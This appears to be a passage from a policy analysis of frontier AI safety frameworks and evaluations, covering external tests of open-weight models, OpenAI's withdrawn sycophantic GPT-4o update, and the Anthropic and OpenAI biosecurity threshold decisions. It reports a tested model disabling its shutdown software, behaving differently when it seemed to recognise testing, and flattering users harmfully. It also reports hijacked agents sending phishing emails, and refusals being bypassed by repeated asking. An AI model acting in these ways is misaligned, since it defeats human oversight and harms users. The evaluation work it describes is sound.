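DeepSeek now has a published framework, but some companies that signed the Seoul commitments have none. A 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists who has published what, names 01.AI, MiniMax and NVIDIA in addition to the six original signatories missing from METR's count. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

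NVIDIA has since published a framework, leaving eight of the twenty signatories without one as of December 2025. Some of those eight may have published one after that date.

IBM's missing framework would be a minor problem if its models stayed well behind the best. The gap matters more at Zhipu AI, because one of its GLM models was the most capable at hacking of all the open-weight models the UK government had tested by July 2026.

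### Testing a model without its developer's help

Outsiders can test a model as soon as it is public, without waiting for a safety report. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published results for three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

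CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also built AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

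The US government had a political interest in the result. CAISI evaluated Chinese models on instructions from President Trump's AI plan, and the commerce secretary announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". The choice of models and tests could have favoured American companies, and outsiders can't repeat the private tests. But the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. A more serious limitation is that the figure is based on a count of responses and doesn't show how many would have helped an attacker.

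CAISI tested V4 soon after its release, as reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026). Because V4's weights are open, CAISI could run the model on cloud hardware without DeepSeek's cooperation. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, put it about eight months behind. V4 solved an estimated 32% of a collection of difficult hacking exercises, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

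DeepSeek made V4 look more capable than CAISI found it to be. Companies choose the benchmarks in a technical report partly to impress customers, so such a report is a poor substitute for a risk assessment. CAISI's evaluation isn't a full substitute either, because it covers ability and cost but not safeguards.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked more closely at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares V4 Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with little security experience to problems for specialists.

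They also ran the models ten times on a simulated company network. Attacking the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with the best closed models released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

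AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It treats the results from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker would face. The researchers also didn't try very hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. They warn that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

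V4 Pro's safeguards occasionally made it refuse a task, but the researchers overcame this by asking again a few times. At the developers' advertised prices, a run on the simulated network would have cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to write exploits.

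Private groups can also run such tests. Fangcun AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the interface open to any customer. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, when the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, but cautioned that it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

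### What tests of a released model can't show

Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that outside researchers have more opportunity to scrutinize open-weight models than closed ones. One could use this argument to defend a developer that releases its weights but writes little about risk. Researchers can study such a model directly, and even remove its refusals to see what it can do. With a closed model, they usually test the model and the company's filters together, so they can't easily tell what someone who stole the weights could do with it.

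But even unlimited access to a model doesn't show outsiders how its developer decided to release it. Companies may use a model internally before release, and tests of the public version won't uncover anything that went wrong during that time. Outsiders also can't learn from the model which safeguards the company considered and rejected, whether any staff objected, or how much risk the executives thought they were accepting. Two equally dangerous models would get the same test results even if one company had carefully debated the danger for months and the other had never discussed it.

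Outsiders also often test models too late to affect the release. If they find a serious problem in a closed model, the developer can still add filters, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights.

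## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' impressions against test scores

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version did well in automated tests, and users who tried it early liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

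Outsiders know a lot about this decision because OpenAI published two accounts of it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", but compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage. A company's account of its own mistake deserves some caution, though OpenAI had little reason to invent something as embarrassing as overruling its own experts.

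### How a flattering model passed its tests

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as seeking human approval, often through answers that look better to the person judging them but are not better.

A model can pick this up from the way OpenAI trains it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

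Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably increased the sycophancy further.

The updated model then went through several checks. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide. OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

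None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The A/B test was misleading because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

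The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* gives a less flattering account, based on New York Times reporting. An internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic, but management overrode the warning because it prioritized engagement. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had made daily and weekly return rates the decisive measures of success. If the warning was about the April update, someone at OpenAI had identified sycophancy by name before the launch. That would make the decision to launch look considerably worse, though it wouldn't strictly contradict OpenAI, which wrote only that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing.

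### Five days in April

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April without announcing it, because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle. Users soon complained about ChatGPT's flattery, some of which was dangerous. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

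By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours. The episode was corrected quickly, in about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare kind of bad answer could have reached many people.

Concern about GPT-4o continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. The company tried to retire the model in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and retired it permanently on 13 February 2026. The Decoder reports that a California judge that month consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in one case, killed someone. The lawsuits don't establish that the chatbot caused these events, and the events shouldn't be blamed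 on the April update, which was live for five days. But the lawsuits suggest that going back to an earlier version of GPT-4o didn't solve the problem.

### Two lessons about informal judgement

OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that did not show up in any of the measurements, and they did so by using the model at length, much as customers would. People can notice a problem before anyone has thought of a test for it. This might suggest that OpenAI should have trusted its experts over its tests.

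One correct warning doesn't show that testers are reliable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but the company doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out fine. If they had complained about every update, it would have been more reasonable for OpenAI to ignore them this time. Their warning that the model felt "slightly off" was a good reason to investigate, but it was too vague to show what needed fixing.

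OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed, though it presents the choice as between launching the update and withholding it. The update wasn't urgent, so a delay would have done little harm.

The opposite lesson is that informal judgement is too easy to overrule. A failed safety evaluation could stop a launch, but the process didn't give an expert's unease the same power. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy but didn't require anyone to check for it before a release.

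This lesson is more defensible, though not every rule would have helped. A requirement to pass every existing test would have changed nothing, because the update did pass. A rule that let any uneasy tester stop a launch would probably have caused so many delays that OpenAI would have dropped the rule. The company could instead have required someone to investigate the testers' concerns and answer them in writing before the launch.

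The decision to launch was also an informal judgement, because no published rule required OpenAI to give trial users' approval more weight than experts' doubts. Someone at OpenAI chose to do so, and the trial results made that choice easier to defend.

### What OpenAI promised to change

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems with hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability or personality could block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good, so testers' impressions alone can be enough to stop a launch.

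The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and publish their known limitations.

These changes are improvements, especially the explicit permission to stop a launch when no test has failed. However, OpenAI didn't say how serious a concern has to be to stop a launch, or who decides when experts and trial users disagree. The people who approved the April update could follow the new process and make the same decision again, but they would have to consider the model's behaviour formally, which makes a warning harder to dismiss.

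### A risk outside the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI could make this decision without violating its Preparedness Framework, which it had updated on 15 April, nine days before the release. The framework covers incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but the GPT-4o update mainly changed the model's manner. The framework's thresholds are defined by capabilities, so they don't cover behavioural tendencies such as sycophancy.

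In the same revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it had tracked as a risk with four levels in the 2023 version. A model at the lowest level was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. At High, it could match a person able to change opinion across a country, and at Critical it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI could release a model only if every tracked risk, including persuasion, was Medium or lower after safeguards.

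When OpenAI explained the removal, it didn't go through its five criteria for tracked risks one by one. The table shows a plausible way to apply them to flattery and persuasion.

| Criterion | Flattery | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the ability to severe harm | Doubtful; the known paths lead to harm to individuals | Probably met, for example through manipulation of a whole country |
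| **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Partly met; flattery is easier to measure than the damage it does | Disputed |
| **Severe:** thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not met by any one case, though many cases might add up | Doubtful; damage to democracy is hard to count in deaths or dollars |
| **Net new:** the outcome was out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost | Arguably met because of the scale | Arguably met because of the low cost |
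| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Mostly not met; harm builds up over time and OpenAI can withdraw the model | Mostly not met, though a manipulated election is hard to reverse |

Flattery most clearly fails the last criterion and probably fails the severity criterion too. Persuasion is a closer case. The definition of severe harm doesn't require all the deaths to occur in one incident, so OpenAI could in principle count damage spread across hundreds of millions of users, though whether to do so is a matter of judgement.

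OpenAI has a fair argument for setting a high threshold for the harms its framework covers. It says other safety measures deal with lesser harms, and it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size. A framework that covered every way a chatbot can hurt someone might make it harder to concentrate on biological weapons.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote one critic of the change, the AI ethics researcher Courtney Radsch, who argued that persuasion could be gravely dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the change, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. That is a decent reason not to set a strict threshold, but it doesn't justify ending the study of persuasion under the framework. OpenAI had created a separate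 list of "research categories" for risks that don't yet meet the criteria, and it left persuasion off that list too.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left persuasion to the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Within days, the GPT-4o update showed the weakness of relying on the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy but did not prevent OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic model.

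Keeping persuasion in the framework probably wouldn't have prevented this. The old thresholds compared a model's arguments with those of human persuaders, but a flattering model reinforces what the user already believes.

### How OpenAI has tested for these risks since

OpenAI has built many more tests for harms below the catastrophic level. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the number of poor responses by 65–80%. The company added a test for mental health and another for what it calls unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

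The 2026 system cards include longer tests in which a simulated user talks to the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The user's messages depend on the model's answers, so the tests can reveal problems that appear only late in a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. The card also includes separate tests for users under 18.

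An earlier card is more useful for judging the promises of 2025, because some of the results got worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 90.1% of the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in simulated self-harm conversations complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT, so the share that broke the policies tripled to 9.9%. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model because trials with real users hadn't shown an increase in bad responses. It promised to keep monitoring the model and investigate the difference.

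As with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI trusted a user trial over a warning from another source. But this time the company looked for harmful answers, not just whether people liked the model, and it published the result that counted against the release. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, so the 9.9% doesn't apply to ordinary use. However, OpenAI doesn't state in the card how large a decline would have stopped the launch. The card's table of contents also lists no separate test for sycophancy, although OpenAI may run one without publishing the results.

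The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 raised a similar question. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, notes that the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor, though it invented tool results much less often. OpenAI suspected that false alarms in the measurement explained the increase and planned to investigate. Thezvi objects that a developer without time to investigate should assume the worst. His standard is strict, but OpenAI had said that deception and reliability problems could block a launch.

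OpenAI has also released MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 invented conversations that other developers can use. More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop it. Two specialists independently wrote the marking criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* cautions that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol to mark it and published the scores, so the results aren't an independent clinical validation.

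Outside researchers have found improvements too. A study by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London, described in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These studies support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but they don't show whether a tester's unease would now stop a launch.

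## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: safeguards applied because a risk could not be ruled out

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. A month later, in May 2025, Anthropic acted on doubts about a much graver danger by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks.

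Both companies feared that their model could help someone with little training to make a biological weapon. Neither could show that it would.

### Anthropic's rule for cases of doubt

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which includes basic protection against theft and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. For ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous biological content. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company also uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which would slow down a thief because the files are so large.

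Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) requires ASL-3 safeguards for a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline is what the same people could do with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023. In a footnote, Anthropic admits that it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It keeps a confidential list of the abilities that would worry it.

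The same policy requires Anthropic to show that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even if outsiders improve it with widely available methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether Anthropic has shown this. They first receive a report from the team that tests for dangerous abilities and a critique from another internal team. If Anthropic can't show it, the company "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

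Anthropic concluded that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Claude Opus 4 (*System Card*, 2025). It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model covered by the same system card, stayed at ASL-2.

Anthropic had other reasons for the decision besides the test results. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that, after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next top model the stronger safeguards even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to start finding their faults.

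This may explain why, in the public announcement, Anthropic describes ASL-3 as required for any model that it hasn't found to be sufficiently far below the threshold, but describes its own decision as a precaution that the policy "allows". Both can be true if Anthropic chose to apply ASL-3 before the tests and the results then made it mandatory. The difference matters if Anthropic ever wants to remove the safeguards. It could drop a voluntary precaution at any time, but if the safeguards are required, it would first have to make the case that Opus 4 is sufficiently far below the threshold.

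### What the tests of Opus 4 found

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

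The internet group averaged 25%. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. All participants made critical errors.

Anthropic had estimated that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while an increase of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, so applying that cut-off mechanically would have cleared the model on this test. Anthropic instead judged the result too close to the cut-off.

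That was sensible with so few participants. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 percentage points on both averages. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been above 2.8.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off of five in this trial. The internet group scored 25% and nobody can score more than 100%, so the ratio could not exceed four. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two groups' scores. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave its status in doubt, but it could not show that a model was over the threshold.

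Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They had no pass mark and wrote a report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

The other tests pointed in different directions.

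| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% suggests the model is under the threshold; above 80% suggests it is over | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
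| Designing DNA orders that evade safety screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 passed the upper cut-off on one virology task, but did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions. Another test used virology questions with images, but it was uninformative because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human experts.

Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic calls for additional evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 for it, because Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and it helped people less in the planning trial. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but Anthropic could also have said that it could not rule out the risk. The choice between these conclusions depends on how much doubt the people in charge will tolerate, as well as on the model.

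### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI announced on 17 July that it would treat ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, so several minor improvements could together take a new model across it. This is a good argument against comparing every model only with the one before it, since a company that did so might never notice that it had crossed a threshold.

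Much of the evidence showed only modest progress. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, although even GPT-4o had beaten the average human score. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but lower than the median expert.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, found that the agent performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very difficult questions that required a thorough literature search, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

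OpenAI also asked seven specialists to try the agent for three to five hours each. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could have set back even a semi-experienced attacker by months. OpenAI's threshold is about novices, so the specialists' judgements were indirect evidence at best. None of the biological evaluations OpenAI lists for the agent compared novices with and without it.

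The two companies reached similar decisions under different rules. Anthropic's policy requires staff who remain unsure after testing to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's passage on determinations has no such rule, but OpenAI promises elsewhere in the framework to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. If staff put the chance at 20%, Anthropic would probably have to apply its safeguards, while OpenAI would not have to start building them. OpenAI therefore did more in July than its written rule required, while Anthropic made the decision its rule indicated.

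Readers also learn less from OpenAI's phrase "definitive evidence" than from Anthropic's account. A company will rarely have definitive evidence that its model can help a novice build a weapon unless somebody tries it, so the phrase could describe anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

### Why doubt can be a reason to act

A company that doesn't know whether a model is over the threshold risks either applying unnecessary safeguards or releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

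Needless safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate work. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add a moderate amount of computing and to block some harmless requests. When OpenAI tested its monitor on deliberately difficult examples, about a third of what it flagged was content it wasn't meant to catch. Such errors could be a nuisance for a scientist working on a vaccine, but the scientist can complain, and the company can adjust the filter or turn it off.

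A model released without the safeguards it needs could contribute to an attack that kills a very large number of people. The developer may get no warning beforehand, since an attacker won't report that the model was helpful. It also can't recall stolen weights.

Because the second mistake is so much worse, a company can have good reason to apply safeguards even if it thinks the model is probably harmless. They are worth having if

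p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, H is the harm that the safeguards would be expected to prevent if it is, and C is what they cost. Dividing both sides by H shows how much doubt is enough: the company should act if p is greater than C/H. If the expected harm is a hundred times the cost, a 1% chance is enough.

Nobody knows H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards cost $50 million a year and would stop half of the attacks a dangerous model makes possible, and that one attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If releasing such a model without safeguards adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, the safeguards prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, and the company should apply them if p is above 10%. At an added chance of 1 in 100, it should apply them if p is above 1%. At 1 in 10,000, it should apply them only if it is certain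 that the model is over the threshold.

Experts could easily disagree by that much about the chance of an attack. The argument therefore shows that doubt can justify safeguards, but not how much doubt is needed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a probability that its model was over the threshold, or the probability at which it would have applied safeguards.

A company also pays for its own safeguards, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore demand too much evidence of danger before acting. This incentive makes the decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent more creditable, but it is also a reason not to leave every such decision to companies.

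OpenAI's Boaz Barak made the argument less formally, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI used the same reasoning a year later, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking.

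### Objections to precautionary decisions

One objection is that a company that applies safeguards because it can't rule out a risk never has to define its threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 without determining how much help counts as significant, and OpenAI did not have to decide what counts as meaningful help. In the system card for *GPT-5*, its next major model, OpenAI used almost the same wording, again citing a lack of "definitive evidence" and a "precautionary approach".

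The defence is that people need protection from a dangerous model whether or not anyone has defined the danger precisely. If Anthropic had waited for a better definition, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it with weaker safeguards. But the company still needs a definition eventually, both to justify removing the safeguards and to know when to move to the next level. Anthropic still had to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4, and called its work on that threshold "preliminary". The same problem arose again in 2026, when Anthropic ruled out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 with the help of a survey of sixteen employees.

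Critics also object that outsiders can't check whether the safeguards are in place. The AI Lab Watch post *ChatGPT Agent* complains that OpenAI didn't say whether it had introduced the security controls that its framework requires for a High model. The post argues that even if OpenAI had said it had, the claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

This is largely true of security but less true of filters, because anyone can try to get dangerous answers out of a public model, and both companies offered rewards to selected researchers who found a way past the biological safeguards. Anthropic also promised to tell the US government when a model needs stronger protections than ASL-2, and to commission a review roughly once a year of whether it had followed its policy, though that review wouldn't show whether its decisions were right.

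A company can also change what its safeguards have to achieve. In a policy update on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level didn't warrant such protection. That may be right, but a reader who saw only the label "ASL-3" wouldn't have known that the company had just made the standard easier to meet.

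The most cynical objection is that these decisions are advertising. A company that warns of a model's dangerous knowledge also tells customers how capable the model is, and gets credit for being responsible. OpenAI did get some of that credit in the coverage. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a "significant step".

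Publicity may well have been a motive, but it doesn't explain the whole decision well, because OpenAI could have issued a warning without also monitoring all of the agent's traffic and blocking some legitimate users. A company can want good publicity and still be right about the risk. It is more worrying that the public depended on OpenAI's choice. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer, which wrote that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

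### A later trial in a real laboratory

Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and Anthropic warned that text-based trials are a substantially weaker guide to real attacks. Hong and colleagues published better evidence in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The participants attempted tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic material.

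The trial's main result was null. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. With so few completions, the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect.

The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

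This result makes it less likely that the models of 2025 could take a complete beginner all the way to a weapon. It also suggests that Anthropic's planning trial overstated the practical help a novice would get, though the two studies measured different things. The later trial doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to apply safeguards, because they had to decide before its results existed and its interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit to an attacker.

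The trial would also be a weak reason to remove the safeguards now. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and the result provides little evidence about attackers with laboratory experience, whom OpenAI's specialists expected to benefit most.

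## Claude Opus 4.6: a threshold ruled out by a survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. In February 2026 the company had to decide whether a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. It ruled this out, although it describes its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model". Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests Anthropic had built to show that a model lacked this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees.

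### The threshold for automating AI research

AI developers already use their own models to write code and run experiments. If a model could do this work without people, AI might improve so quickly that Anthropic's "current approaches to risk assessment and mitigation might become infeasible". Anthropic also treats this ability as an early warning that models can do other kinds of research and act with a lot of autonomy.

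The policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. A lower checkpoint applied to models that could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and a higher threshold, AI R&D-5, applied to models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

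Once a model crosses AI R&D-4, Anthropic must protect it with ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. The company must also identify in writing the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and explain how it has reduced them to an acceptable level.

Anthropic considers AI R&D-4 a very high threshold. A junior researcher does many short tasks that a model can already do, but also has to keep a project going for weeks, work with colleagues and judge what matters. A model that can do only the short tasks doesn't meet the threshold.

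### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

A model that fails Anthropic's tests for this threshold can't replace an entry-level researcher, but one that passes may still be unable to do the whole job.

Anthropic built its tests for AI R&D-4 in-house, so outsiders can't repeat them.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | Average above 100 times; best result 190 times, or 427 times with an experimental scaffold |
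| Forecasting a time series, medium version | Error of 5.8 or less | 5.76 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 (not reached) |
| Building a scaffold that makes a weaker model better at a text-based task | Score of 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | Score of 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions |
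| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of test cases | 98.2% of basic cases, 65.83% of complex ones (not reached) |
| Small research projects modelled on Anthropic's own work | Score of 0.6 | 0.6124 |

Anthropic concluded that most of these tests were saturated. It named time-series forecasting as the exception in its main set of tests, but by its own figures the model also fell well short on the complex compiler cases, which represent about 40 hours of human work. These failures are some evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, though the compiler result is limited evidence because many good researchers have never written a compiler.

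The system card is inconsistent about how much the tests counted. Anthropic calls its main set of tests "load-bearing" in one passage but writes in another that it did not use automated tests to rule out the threshold. The rest of the card fits the second statement better.

The results also don't consistently follow the order of the levels they are supposed to represent. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests for the higher threshold but narrowly missed the lower checkpoint. For that checkpoint, Anthropic uses 45 difficult problems from a public software benchmark, and the model solved 21.24 of them on average, below the cut-off of 22.5.

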